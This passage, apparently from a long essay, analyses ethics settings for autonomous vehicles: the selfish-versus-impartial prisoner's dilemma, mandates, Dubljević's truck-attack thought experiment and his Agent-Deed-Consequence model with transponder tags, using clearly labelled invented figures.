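To apply this to cars with invented numbers, suppose an owner's yearly risk of death from their own car is 4 in a million if the car is impartial and 1 in a million if it is selfish. Owners also walk, cycle and meet other traffic, so other people's cars add a risk of 2 in a million if those cars are impartial and 8 if they are selfish. The table gives one owner's total risk, in deaths per million people per year.

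| | Everyone else impartial | Everyone else selfish |
|---|---|---|
| This owner impartial | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4 + 8 = 12 |
| This owner selfish | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 8 = 9 |

Choosing the selfish setting cuts this owner's risk by 3, whatever everyone else does. The same table applies to every other owner, so if they all choose the selfish setting, each ends up with a risk of 9 when they could have had 6. On this argument, even people who began with an impartial setting would eventually switch once they realised that selfish owners were taking advantage of them. Gogoll and Müller therefore want the government to impose an industry standard on manufacturers. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, quotes the maxim the standard would follow: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

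In *Ethical decision-making in autonomous vehicles*, a master's thesis at Tampere University, Sell (2023) also argues for a mandatory utilitarian setting and claims that individual AVs would then have no incentive to deviate. The table suggests otherwise, because an owner who secretly reprogrammed the car would still cut their risk from 6 to 3. A mandate would therefore need inspections or software that owners cannot alter.

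Sell also cites computer simulations by Kumfer and Burgess (2015), who ran 100,000 virtual emergencies and counted the deaths under several moral theories. The utilitarian rule led to the fewest deaths, which is unsurprising because it aims to minimise them. The next best rule led to 2.88 times as many, and an egoist rule came second to last. But the simulations did not compare a mandatory setting with a personal one. No simulated owner chose a setting, so the results can't show whether free choice would lead to general selfishness.

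### What the game takes for granted

The example with three people depends on everyone being equally likely to travel alone. Someone who always travels alone would die in every such crash under the mandate, but in only half of them if both cars were selfish. A solo driver who knows these odds therefore has no selfish reason to support the mandate. Someone who always travels with a companion would never die under it. Gogoll and Müller recognise that their rule might encourage people to share cars, and see some benefits in that.

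The payoff table has the same weakness. Suppose a wealthy commuter goes everywhere by car and has only a quarter of the usual exposure to other people's vehicles. Those vehicles add a risk of 0.5 in a million if they are impartial and 2 in a million if they are selfish. The commuter's total risk is 4.5 in a million when every car is impartial and 3 when every car is selfish, so the mandate makes the commuter less safe. The tipping point is half the usual exposure, where both totals are 5.

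People who own no car are at the other extreme. They gain the most from a mandate, since their risk is 2 if all cars are impartial and 8 if all are selfish, but they have no setting to choose and so are not players in the game. Gogoll and Müller leave open whether "all people affected" should include pedestrians or only people in vehicles. Under the narrower reading, cars could be impartial towards each other's occupants and still selfish towards pedestrians. Including pedestrians makes the case for a mandate much stronger, but the case then rests partly on fairness to people who have no say, rather than only on what each owner would want for themselves.

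The structure of the game does not depend on how often dilemmas occur. If they were a hundred times rarer, every number in the table would shrink by the same factor. The selfish setting would still have the advantage, but only by 0.03 in a million per year, and many owners might never bother to look for the setting. Bonnefon and colleagues expect such cases to be rare but emotionally vivid, and so to influence people's decisions disproportionately. If they are right, owners might choose the selfish setting for a trivial gain in safety, or refuse a car with a mandated setting over an equally trivial loss.

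The game also assumes that a selfish setting costs the owner nothing. Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for egoistic settings, and Sell suggests higher premiums or taxes to encourage cooperation. In the invented numbers, a selfish setting adds 6 in a million to other owners' risk. If courts awarded $10 million for each death, an insurer would have to charge about $60 a year more to cover this. The setting lowers the owner's own risk by 3 in a million, which is worth $30 a year to someone who values their own life at the same $10 million. Most such owners would turn the knob back to impartial without any mandate. But rich owners could pay the extra premium and keep the selfish setting, and pedestrians would bear the danger.

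### Cars with no setting

Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory ethics settings. If people choose for themselves, most will choose selfishly and use strangers merely as a means to their own survival. If the state chooses, it uses whoever is outnumbered merely as a means to save others, and it takes a life-or-death decision away from the individual.

Bracanović argues that utilitarians should also doubt the mandate, comparing it to the philosopher John Harris's "survival lottery", a thought experiment in which a computer picks healthy people at random and doctors kill them so that their organs can save two or more patients each. More people survive, but everyone lives in fear of being picked. Bracanović thinks a car that sacrifices whoever is in the smaller group would cause similar fear, and so defends AVs with no rule for choosing one life over another, but concedes that a mandatory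 setting would save more lives.

The comparison with a survival lottery fits bystander C in the example emergency, who is safe until the car swerves. It fits A and B less well, because they are already in the car's path. It is also unclear whether the mandate would frighten people, since they already accept a random risk of death in traffic and the mandate would lower it. Bracanović replies that a survival lottery would also improve everyone's odds but would still terrify them.

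A car without a setting must also do something when it can't stop. If it brakes in its lane, it probably hits A and B, and a programmer knew in advance that it would act this way. Contissa and colleagues' argument about programmers applies here too, because choosing a default beforehand is as deliberate as choosing a swerve.

### Whether a mandate could cost lives

A more practical objection is that requiring the utilitarian setting could delay adoption, as Bonnefon and colleagues feared, and the delay could kill more people than the setting saves. *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles*, by Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, lists ethical dilemmas, overreactions to accidents and the opacity of the software as three psychological obstacles to adoption.

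A rough calculation shows how short a delay would be enough. Suppose that a country has 40,000 road deaths a year with human drivers and would have 10,000 if it switched entirely to AVs. A utilitarian mandate would prevent 1 per cent of the remaining deaths, leaving 9,900, but would delay the switch by D years. All these figures are invented. Over 30 years the totals are:

without the mandate: 30 × 10,000 = 300,000 deaths

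with the mandate: 40,000 × D + 9,900 × (30 − D) = 297,000 + 30,100 × D deaths

The totals are equal when the delay D is 3,000 ÷ 30,100 years, or about 36 days. A longer delay would cause more deaths than the mandate would prevent in three decades.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If the mandate prevented 10 per cent of the remaining deaths, the break-even delay would be almost a year. If AVs were only 10 per cent safer than human drivers and the mandate again prevented 1 per cent of deaths, the break-even delay would be about two and a half years. The objection is therefore strongest if AVs are much safer than human drivers and dilemma situations are rare, which is what most supporters of the technology expect.

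It is much less certain that a mandate would delay adoption at all. The main evidence is the drop in stated willingness to buy in the 2015 surveys, and nobody knows how to convert that into days of delay. A government could also let AVs spread first and change the setting later through a software update. On the first set of figures, waiting five years would lead to 500 more deaths, about as many as a six-day delay in adoption. This approach would fail if buyers expected the mandate and held back anyway.

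### When a taxi company owns the car

All of this assumes that people own their cars. A passenger in a driverless taxi has no car to configure but can still choose between companies, and Contissa and colleagues expect market pressure to favour passengers whether people "buy or rent". Bracanović quotes a hypothetical case from Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019) in which two companies sell self-driving cars. Both companies' cars eliminate 80 per cent of road deaths. Pedestrians account for half of the remaining deaths with one company's cars and nine in ten with the other's, and passengers account for the rest. Bonnefon and his co-authors predict that customers would flock to the second company.

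If taxi passengers behaved in the same way, the prisoner's dilemma would remain, with companies as the players instead of owners. But the difference in risk on a single ride would be tiny, and passengers would probably care more about the fare and the wait unless a company advertised its setting. A fleet owner may also have to pay compensation when its cars hit pedestrians, which gives it a reason to protect them that a private owner with cheap insurance lacks. A company that carried everyone in a city would have even more reason, because the pedestrians would also be its customers. In the payoff table, it would compare only the 6 and the 9.

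In a taxi fleet, the company's choices probably matter more than they would with private cars, and individuals' choices less. The company would also lose the legal advantage of the knob because, like the programmer, it faces no danger itself. It could let passengers set a knob in its app, returning the choice and perhaps some of the liability to them. But two strangers sharing a taxi might want different settings, and the formula allows only one value of x.

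## The truck attack and other ways a single rule could worsen outcomes

No matter who picks a car's ethics setting, other people can learn it and adapt their behaviour, and some of them may intend harm. Dubljević (2020) argued in *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles* that selfish and utilitarian cars would both make a vehicle attack deadlier, because neither accounts for malicious intent.

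### Five attackers in a truck

The argument is a thought experiment. Five attackers drive a truck at pedestrians and head-on at AVs, on a road that both share with ordinary cars. Each AV in the truck's path can either collide with it or swerve and hit a pedestrian.

A utilitarian AV with nobody on board hits the pedestrian because that causes one death on the pavement instead of five in the truck. A selfish AV also hits the pedestrian, but to protect its passengers or bodywork. Dubljević counts the owner's property among the things a selfish car protects, and gives an example in which one person dies either way. Hitting the pedestrian does $100 of damage to the car and hitting the truck does $20,000, so the selfish AV hits the pedestrian.

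The deaths then accumulate because each AV evaluates only its own encounter. Suppose ten AVs meet the truck in turn and each swerves into one pedestrian. Ten pedestrians die, and the cars save the same five attackers ten times, leaving them free to continue. Yet each swerve, evaluated separately, appears to save five lives and lose one, for a total of 50 saved and 10 lost. Attackers who knew the rule in advance could plan an attack to exploit it.

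Dubljević cites the 2016 Bastille Day attack in Nice, where a man drove a 19-tonne truck through crowds for five minutes and almost two kilometres, killing 86 people and injuring 458. No AVs were present, and the attacker was alone. If an empty utilitarian AV had met him, the choice would have been between his death and one pedestrian's, and a utilitarian rule would not have favoured hitting the pedestrian. The argument against utilitarian cars therefore depends on how many people are in the truck.

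The thought experiment also assumes that a collision would kill the attackers, but people in a 19-tonne truck are in little danger from a car. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five attackers had a 5 per cent chance of dying if the car hit the truck, and the pedestrian had a 90 per cent chance of dying if the car hit them instead. Hitting the truck would mean 0.25 expected deaths and hitting the pedestrian 0.9. An empty utilitarian AV that estimated harm from speed and mass, as the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues does, would hit the truck. If the AV carried a passenger with a 70 per cent chance of dying in a collision with the truck, the truck's total would rise to 0.95 and the AV would swerve into the pedestrian, but because of the risk to its passenger rather than to the attackers. The thought experiment works better against selfish cars, since a heavy truck is one of the worst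 things for their passengers to hit.

### Short-sighted harm counting

Even if a collision would kill all five attackers, a utilitarian would not want the AV to swerve. Total expected harm includes harm to the people the attackers will kill later. If the attackers die in the collision, the attack presumably ends. With N standing for the number of people the truck would otherwise go on to kill, the totals for an empty AV are:

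hit the truck: 5 deaths

hit the pedestrian: 1 + N deaths

Hitting the truck is better whenever N is more than 4. In Nice, someone died every 3.5 seconds on average. At that rate, the AV should hit the truck if the attack would otherwise last more than about 14 seconds. If a passenger were certain to die in the collision, the threshold would rise from four later victims to five, or about 17 seconds.

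The collision might also leave the attackers alive and the truck moving. That possibility doesn't strengthen the case for swerving, because it lowers the expected number of deaths in the truck as well as the number of later victims saved, while swerving still kills a pedestrian for certain. If the collision had an even chance of killing all five attackers and ending the attack, and otherwise did neither, the threshold for an empty AV would fall to three later victims.

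The argument therefore applies to harm counting that stops at the end of the present crash, not to utilitarianism as such. Dubljević partly concedes this in a footnote, where he grants that "a more complex version" of a utilitarian-inspired algorithm might do better. He adds that he knew of no work on utilitarian AVs that treated malicious intent as a serious issue.

The short-sightedness comes from what engineers put into the cost function. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, proposed scoring each path by the severity of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The outcomes can include property damage, injury and death. The formula doesn't limit how far into the future they extend, so an engineer could list "the truck kills 20 more people" as an outcome. In practice, planners look only a few seconds ahead. The attack in Nice lasted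 300 seconds, but *Mosaic*, the research system with two planners, checks only for collisions within two seconds.

So Dubljević's argument is a fair warning about software that someone might build, even though it doesn't apply to the theory behind that software. Correcting the software would be hard. An AV that counted later victims would have to estimate their number, and for the first few seconds a truck full of attackers may look like a truck with failed brakes. If the AV guessed wrong, it might ram five innocent people. An AV built on Dubljević's own Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model would also need evidence before it labelled the truck hostile and stopped giving way to it.

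The same kind of mistake can happen without malicious intent. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, imagines an AV waiting at a junction while children cross in front of it. A pickup truck is about to hit it from behind, which would damage the car and perhaps give its passenger whiplash. The AV turns right to avoid the collision, and the truck continues through the junction and kills a couple of the children. Software that recognised malicious intent would not prevent this, but software that counted the harm to the children would keep the car where it was.

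Nobody appears to have published a simulation of the truck attack, so it remains a thought experiment. In *What Ethical Models for Autonomous Vehicles Don't Address*, North Carolina State University's press release about the paper, Dubljević called for rigorous driving-simulation studies before supposedly ethical AVs regularly share the road with people.

The closest published simulations are of intersections without traffic lights. *Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making Framework for Considering Malicious Behavior at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) simulates an AV driving straight on while a malicious vehicle turns left without slowing or giving way. *Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (2019) simulates four vehicles at once. When three were accommodating and one was selfish, all four crossed without a collision. Selfish vehicles sometimes even shortened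 the average crossing time, possibly because the others let them go first. Neither simulation includes a crowd, or a series of AVs that must each choose between a truck and a pedestrian, and the number of deaths that short-sighted AVs would add to an attack is unknown.

### The rider with the helmet

Harm minimisation can produce troubling results even when the car counts the harms correctly. Goodall's utilitarian car hits the motorcyclist with a helmet because that rider is more likely to survive. In the 2014 paper, Goodall also notes that a car that minimised the cost of damage would hit the cheaper of two vehicles, and that in a severe crash it would hit the one with the better safety rating.

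Details about the people inside could make the choice even stranger. Goodall quotes an analysis of American fatal crashes by Leonard Evans, which compares the two drivers in a collision between identical cars. A 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, a woman 28 per cent more likely than a man of similar age, and a drunk driver twice as likely as a sober one. A car that used this information would tend to steer towards young people, men and sober drivers.

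Lin worries that some riders might stop wearing helmets to avoid being the preferred target, and that some buyers might avoid brands with a reputation for safety. Riders who stopped wearing helmets would be much worse off overall, because they would lose protection in every other crash. In the laboratory tests reported in *Traumatic Head and Brain Injuries in Helmeted Motorcycle Crashes* (2025), certified helmets reduced the Head Injury Criterion, a score based on how violently the head accelerates, by 92 per cent on average.

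Riders who left their helmets at home so that AVs would avoid hitting them would be putting themselves at greater risk, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a helmet lowers the chance of death in a crash from 10 per cent to 6 per cent. Wearing it reduces the rider's risk of death by 4 percentage points in each ordinary crash, but adds 6 points each time an AV hits the rider instead of someone without a helmet. Leaving it at home would be safer only if AVs faced that choice more than two-thirds as often as the rider had an ordinary crash, and such dilemmas are nowhere near that common. If riders misjudged the odds and left their helmets off, a utilitarian could count the resulting deaths as a reason to program the car to ignore helmets.

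The complaint about fairness is harder to answer, because it would hold even if nobody changed their behaviour. The car puts the rider in danger because the rider took a precaution. Even outside emergencies, a planner that estimated less harm to helmeted riders might pass slightly closer to them on every trip, much as the AV in the patent Goodall discussed moves towards the small car and away from the truck.

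One reply is that the car should hit the rider without a helmet, who acted recklessly. Lin points out that this means choosing based on who deserves harm instead of minimising it. A planner can include a term for responsibility, as the one by Geisslinger and colleagues does, but it is then no longer purely utilitarian.

Another reply is to choose at random. When Robohub (2014) polled people about the helmet case, they preferred random chance to an informed decision. Lin finds random choice troubling too, because it settles who lives without deliberation when there may be reasons to prefer one outcome. With the same invented figures, choosing at random would also cause more deaths, 8 per 100 such crashes compared with 6 if the car always hit the helmeted rider. Deliberately leaving helmets out of the harm estimate, as Geisslinger and colleagues leave out age and gender, would cause a similar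 increase in deaths.

People often accept worse outcomes for other reasons. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that lowering total harm is not enough to make a system acceptable. Its example is an AV that rolls through stop signs whenever it judges the junction to be clear. Even if a study found that this prevented rear-end collisions and improved safety overall, the public would probably still object to a car that routinely broke the law.

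Goodall proposes that developers, lawyers, engineers and ethicists openly agree on a starting set of rules that nearly everyone accepts. Under these rules, injury is better than death, property damage is better than injury, and vulnerable road users are protected first. The rules would stop a selfish AV from hitting a pedestrian to save $19,900 of bodywork. They wouldn't settle the helmet case, because both riders are vulnerable. Goodall would use a separate safety metric for cases the rules don't decide, and wearing a helmet could again count against the rider under that metric.

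### Cars that always give way

Most people who take advantage of an AV will probably just want to cross the road. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) compares crossing to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians today usually let cars go first, even when they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. If they know a car will stop, they can step out whenever it has room to brake. Cyclists could ride in the middle of the lane for the same reason, and AVs could cut in front of one another. Passengers would have a slow ride, which Millard-Ball compares to a trip along a road full of small children with no adults around (UC Santa Cruz, *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*).

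The opportunities depend on the car's rule. A utilitarian AV would normally stop for anyone, since hitting a person is far worse than a short delay. A strictly selfish AV has little reason to stop for a pedestrian, who can hardly hurt its passengers, but it will give way to a truck. In the worked emergency, the utilitarian car also makes it safer to break the rules together than alone. It swerves towards C to spare A and B, but if A had crossed alone, it would have braked in its lane and probably hit A.

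Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a car that did not always yield. When it was on course to meet a pedestrian, it chose between full speed and half speed every half second. The choice was partly random, and slowing became more likely as the two got closer but was never certain. Each of 27 volunteers made 20 crossings in front of the car. For safety, the car moved at only 0.2 metres per second, the volunteers had to take small steps, and a person on board could cut the power at any time. The pedestrians went first in 57 per cent of the recorded conflicts.

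The volunteers behaved as if a collision were only as bad as losing about three seconds, whereas Soni and Fox would have expected a value of millions of seconds in real traffic. The slow speeds may explain this, or people may have been avoiding an uncomfortably close car rather than a collision. The operator on board had to make three emergency stops. In each case the volunteer admitted to deliberately testing the operator and said that they would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. There were only three incidents, but they are direct evidence that some people will behave more aggressively when they are sure that a vehicle will stop. Soni and Fox did not test a car that always yielded, so they couldn't measure how much the threat of a collision changed people's behaviour.

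The remedy also means that, to save time, the car accepts a small risk of hitting someone. Soni and Fox suggest that the threat could instead be a more frequent but much milder penalty, such as entering a pedestrian's personal space.

Drivers seem to exploit AVs only when they know the rule. *In the driver's mind* (2024) compares earlier studies of the gaps people accept in front of other vehicles. In two studies, drivers who had been told how the AVs would behave accepted shorter gaps with AVs. Studies in which drivers weren't told this found no significant difference, and neither did the paper's own experiment on overtaking. On real roads, people can learn how AVs behave from experience. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites Wen and colleagues' analysis of recorded Waymo traffic, which found that people followed AVs more closely than they followed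 human drivers. Whatever their motive, following closely leaves them less room to stop if the AV brakes.

Several things could limit the problem. While human drivers and AVs share the road, pedestrians may not be able to tell which cars are automated and so may still wait, as Millard-Ball points out in The Drive's report. This is less likely to help with robotaxis that have conspicuous sensors on the roof. Cities could put up fences and enforce the rules on crossing, or they could give busy central streets to pedestrians, who would then benefit from the cars' caution. Companies can also make their cars less timid. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes Waymo cars, long known for extreme politeness, changing lanes in a tunnel assertively enough to surprise the driver behind.

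A more assertive car would still have to stop for a person standing in front of it. Dubljević expected people to exploit utilitarian cars more often for acts such as vandalism than for terrorism, and events so far seem to fit that expectation. Fortune (2023) reported on activists in San Francisco who targeted empty robotaxis with traffic cones. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) describes a more frightening case from January 2026, when a man in San Francisco crossed in front of a Waymo carrying three passengers, turned back, punched its windows, tried to lift it and threatened to kill the passengers. A taxi driver would have driven away, but the Waymo's software stops the car when a person is close by. To let the car escape, engineers would need a reliable way to tell an attacker from an ordinary pedestrian, and a mistake could send the car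 into an innocent person.

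## The Agent-Deed-Consequence model

To help AVs recognise attackers, Dubljević turned to the Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model, a psychological account of quick moral judgments that he and Eric Racine introduced in 2014. In this model, people evaluate three things as good or bad: the agent's character and intentions (A), the deed (D) and its consequences (C). These evaluations combine into an overall moral judgment (MJ) of how acceptable the behaviour was. They correspond to virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism, and Dubljević thinks each theory appeals to people because it captures one part of how they judge.

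The verdict is easy when all three evaluations agree. For mixed cases, the model has formulas such as

[A+][D−][C+] = [MJ+]

which means that people accept a wrong deed if the person meant well and the result was good. North Carolina State University's press release on the 2020 paper gives the example of a driver who runs a red light to get out of the way of a speeding ambulance and so avoids a collision. Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018), in *Deciphering moral intuition*, add two more formulas. People may excuse a bad result if a good person did the right thing ([A+][D+][C−] = [MJ+]), and they may overlook bad character if the deed and the result were both good ([A−][D+][C+] = [MJ+]). In all three, two positives outweigh one negative. The model also separates high-stakes situations, where lives are in danger, from everyday low-stakes ones, because a component can matter more in one than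 in the other.

### Eight versions of a school run

The model's three components can each take two values, so researchers write each story in eight versions. NC State's *To Help Autonomous Vehicles Make Moral Decisions, Researchers Ditch the ‘Trolley Problem’* (2023) describes a story about a parent who is late for the school run and comes to a yellow light.

| Combination | Parent | At the light | Result |
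|---|---|---|---|
| A+ D+ C+ | caring | brakes | child arrives on time |
| A+ D+ C− | caring | brakes | minor crash, child misses school |
| A+ D− C+ | caring | runs the light | child arrives on time |
| A+ D− C− | caring | runs the light | minor crash, child misses school |
| A− D+ C+ | abusive | brakes | child arrives on time |
| A− D+ C− | abusive | brakes | minor crash, child misses school |
| A− D− C+ | abusive | runs the light | child arrives on time |
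| A− D− C− | abusive | runs the light | minor crash, child misses school |

Participants rate what the parent did from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable). To find the effect of running the light, the researchers compare the average rating of the four versions in which the parent runs it with the average of the four in which the parent brakes. They measure the effects of character and the result in the same way.

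### What changes people's ratings

The 2018 study used two stories unrelated to traffic. In the low-stakes story, a man learns that he may have syphilis. Depending on the version, he has been faithful to his wife or has cheated on her, he tells her the truth or lies, and he turns out to be healthy or she develops symptoms. In the high-stakes story, a jewel thief hijacks a small plane. A martial arts instructor on board wants either to protect innocent people or to keep the stolen jewels, he calms the thief or cripples him, and the passengers and pilot live or die.

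The main results of this study come from 1,311 people on Mechanical Turk. One group of 525 rated all eight versions of the syphilis story, and another of 786 rated one version of each story. In a 2020 paper, Dubljević describes the study as confirming the model with 152 professional philosophers and 1,314 lay people, but the philosophers took part only in a pretest, which was used to check the stories and a questionnaire about moral preferences.

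In the second group, telling the truth raised the rating of the syphilis story by 4.17 points, being faithful by 2.05 and a healthy outcome by 1.21. The order changed in the hijacking story, where survival added 2.93 points, calming the thief 1.46 and a good motive 0.50. All three components mattered in both stories, as the model predicts.

The formulas do less well. The published regression coefficients give the second group's average rating for each version:

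| Combination | Syphilis story (low stakes) | Hijacking (high stakes) |
|---|---|---|
| A+ D+ C+ | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| A+ D+ C− | 8.1 | 6.5 |
| A− D+ C+ | 6.0 | 8.7 |
| A+ D− C+ | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| A− D− C− | 1.9 | 4.1 |

The formula for justified rule-breaking, [A+][D−][C+] = [MJ+], fails in the syphilis story if a positive judgment is anything above the scale's midpoint of 5.5. A faithful husband who lies is rated only 4.3, even though he is healthy and nobody comes to harm. The formula holds in the hijacking, but people may not see much wrong with crippling an armed hijacker. Even an instructor who crippled him for the jewels averaged 7.7 if everyone survived. *Cooperative behavior in the workplace*, another study of the model, found that once the deed was bad, neither a good agent nor good consequences appeared to change people's judgment.

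### From hijackings to traffic lights

Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević (2023), in *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios*, applied the model to driving. They object that experiments like the Moral Machine leave out drivers' character and the small decisions, such as speeding towards a junction, that lead to emergencies. They built six low-stakes scenarios in virtual reality and tried them out on 125 people, but the paper only proposes an experiment and reports no ratings.

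Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) collected the first ratings for *Morality on the road*, surveying 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. Each participant read one version of the school run and one version of a story about a man driving a cat to the vet. Whether the driver obeyed the rules had the largest effect (ω² = 0.098, or roughly 10 per cent of the variation in ratings), followed by character (0.051) and the result (0.038). The cat story explained only about 8 per cent of the variation, compared with 49 per cent for the school run, so the researchers repeated the analysis without it and found that all three components still mattered.

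In the school run, a caring parent who braked averaged 7.8, and an abusive parent who ran the light averaged 2.9. The mixed cases were almost equal, at 4.6 for a caring parent who ran the light and 4.7 for an abusive parent who braked. These figures average over good and bad results. Arriving on time added about two points for caring parents. Assuming the result mattered equally whether or not the parent braked, a caring parent who ran the light and arrived on time would score about 5.6. This is almost exactly the midpoint, which weakly supports the formula.

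Philosophers who preferred different moral theories showed no detectable difference in how they weighed the components. In NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?*, Dubljević concludes that "we can generalize the findings" and sees great potential for training AI. But only 37 participants counted as deontologists, fewer than five for each version of a story, so the study could easily have missed a difference.

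The group's latest paper, *Goodness behind a wheel*, shows how unstable the ratings can be. It presented the same two stories to 457 professional ethicists, about half of them in text and the rest in animated videos. Those who watched the videos rated obeying the rule 1.66 points higher than breaking it, while those who read the text rated it 1.37 points lower. These effects nearly cancelled out, leaving a statistically insignificant overall difference of 0.14 points. The result of the drive changed ratings by 1.97 points in text but only 0.13 on video. Only character had a clear effect in the same direction in both formats, averaging 2.39 points.

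The researchers report no compelling explanation for the reversal, but suggest that readers may have seen the violations as minor. In a second study, 146 students watched scenes on a 360-degree screen, and all three components affected their ratings as predicted. Good character raised the students' personal ratings by 3.27 points, obeying the rules by 0.88 and a good result by 0.73. The effect of character may be inflated, because the bad drivers included an abusive parent and a man who was violent towards a stray dog. Moral theory again made no clear difference in either study, and a statistical comparison of the students' ratings strongly favoured the explanation that assumes no difference. The evidence for agreement across theories is therefore stronger than it was in 2025, at least for minor incidents.

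All the drivers in these stories were human, and participants knew how each drive had ended. An AV has to choose an action before the outcome occurs. Pflanzer and colleagues warn of moral luck, the tendency to judge a driver who took a risk and crashed more harshly than one who took the same risk and did not crash. Ratings of expected consequences would be more useful for a planner than ratings of actual ones.

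### Tagging the truck

A car can't detect a driver's character, which had the most consistent effect of the model's three components in the latest studies. Dubljević's 2020 proposal gives the AV a rough substitute for each component. For the deed, the software checks whether an action is legal. For the consequence, it tries to limit the number of people hurt. For the agent, it relies on transponders, radio devices like those that armed forces use to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Every vehicle, automated or not, would need a transponder to be registered.

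Road users who appear to obey the law would have the tag "friend" (A+). Those who break it harmlessly would be "neutral" or "unknown" (A?), and those who do serious harm, for instance by ramming pedestrians or leaving the scene of a crash, would be "enemy" (A−). A further tag, "malfunctioning", would mark broken-down vehicles.

In the truck attack, AVs would at first try to avoid everyone, as other cars would. They would also detect that the truck kept breaking the law in a high-stakes way and share this with one another. Once the truck had a negative tag, an empty AV would no longer swerve out of its way if swerving was illegal. An AV with passengers would stop counting the attackers' lives as a reason to hit a pedestrian. Empty AVs might block the road, since delaying traffic is a small harm compared with letting the attack continue. If the tag took ten seconds to appear, about three people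 would already have died at the rate of the attack in Nice, but AVs that met the truck later would not give way.

Much of this improvement comes from the shared warning rather than the moral model. A utilitarian AV that received the same warning could add the truck's likely future victims to its total, and in most attacks it would also stop giving way. The two designs differ near the end of an attack. Suppose a collision would kill all five attackers and the truck would otherwise kill only one more person. A utilitarian AV would still hit a pedestrian to avoid the collision, because two deaths are fewer than five. An ADC car would not kill the pedestrian to save the attackers, and many people would prefer that.

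### The stalled truck

Vehicle attacks are rare, so a critic could call a universal transponder system a poor use of money. Dubljević replies that the system would also help with everyday problems by letting AVs report hit-and-run drivers to the police automatically and deal better with breakdowns.

Dubljević's example is a freight truck that stalls on a country road with a no-passing line. He argues that utilitarian AVs would wait behind it, since nobody's life is in danger, and a traffic jam would build up. Under the ADC scheme, the truck's transponder sends the "malfunctioning" signal, and the AVs may cross the line if this causes no immediate harm. In the best case, the people in the truck also get the tag "friendly" and an empty AV drives them to the next settlement. Dubljević adds in a footnote that the AV might need an override to stop its passengers from taking control of it.

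The example is a better argument against rigid rule-following than against utilitarianism. A utilitarian has no reason to respect a painted line for its own sake and would count an hour's delay for twenty cars as a harm. An ordinary cost function with a mobility term would also count the delay. Only cars with an absolute ban on crossing the line would wait forever, and engineers could add an exception for stationary vehicles. The transponder would still be useful to signal to the AV that the truck was not about to move.

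### The worked emergency without weights

In the worked example of an emergency, the deed and consequence components favour different options. Braking in the lane is legal but has the highest total risk (0.91), while swerving onto the pavement is illegal but has the lowest (0.62). The AV's own intentions are equally good in every option, so they don't help choose between them. The model can't be used to pick an option until someone decides how much weight each component gets.

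Pflanzer and colleagues suggest giving each component a value from 0 to 1, along with a weight. As an illustration, let the deed score 1 for braking, 0 for the pavement and 0.5 for the barrier, on the grounds that the car leaves its lane but doesn't enter a space reserved for pedestrians. Let the consequence score be 1 minus the total risk. If w is the weight of the deed and 1 − w the weight of the consequence, the scores are:

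brake in lane: 1 × w + 0.09 × (1 − w)

swerve onto pavement: 0 × w + 0.38 × (1 − w)

swerve into barrier: 0.5 × w + 0.25 × (1 − w)

The car takes the action with the highest score. It swerves onto the pavement if w is below about 0.21, hits the barrier if w is between 0.21 and 0.24, and brakes if w is higher. Comparing the sizes of the deed and consequence effects in the experiments gives a w of 0.78 for the syphilis story and 0.33 for the hijacking, so the car would brake and probably hit A and B. But the ethicists' overall ratings in *Goodness behind a wheel* give a w of about 0.12, so the car would swerve towards C.

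The deed scores matter as much as the weights. If swerving into the barrier is scored as fully legal, that option has the highest total at almost any w above 0.12.

The tags add another unknown, because Dubljević doesn't say whether harm to a "neutral" person should count for less than harm to a "friend". C has done nothing wrong and would be a friend, while A and B are crossing against the signal and would probably be neutral. If harm to a neutral person counted for less than about 68 per cent of the same harm to a friend, braking would become the best option on consequences alone, and the car would be redirected from C to A and B.

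Dubljević acknowledges that further experiments would have to establish the weights. In *Moral Complexity in Traffic*, Cecchini and Dubljević make the components easier to program by turning them into driving style, compliance with traffic rules and the distribution of risk, each with its own ethical settings. These are easier to measure than virtue, but somebody still has to choose the settings. An AV also can't infer from its own driving style whether an approaching truck is hostile, so it would still need the tags in an attack.

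### When the tag is wrong

Because attacks are so rare, even a very accurate system could tag far more innocent trucks than hostile ones as enemies. Suppose one truck journey in 100 million is an attack, and the system catches every attack but wrongly tags one innocent journey in a million. It would then tag about 100 innocent journeys for every attack.

The 2020 paper doesn't discuss wrong tags, but parts of the scheme would limit the harm they cause. Dubljević wants enemies "harmlessly detained if possible", so an innocent driver might only be delayed at a roadblock. An AV that refused to swerve illegally could still brake. The "malfunctioning" tag should protect a truck with failed brakes, provided the fault doesn't also affect the transponder. But attackers could send the same signal. Someone who could forge an "enemy" tag for another person's car could do even more harm, since AVs would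 then make less effort to avoid that car.

Cecchini and colleagues discuss a similar problem with aggressive driving. They treat such driving as limited evidence, which a later fact can overturn. For example, a driver who weaves through traffic and sounds the horn may be taking someone to hospital. Cars could broadcast a distress signal in such cases, but the researchers admit that people might abuse it.

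### Who keeps the record

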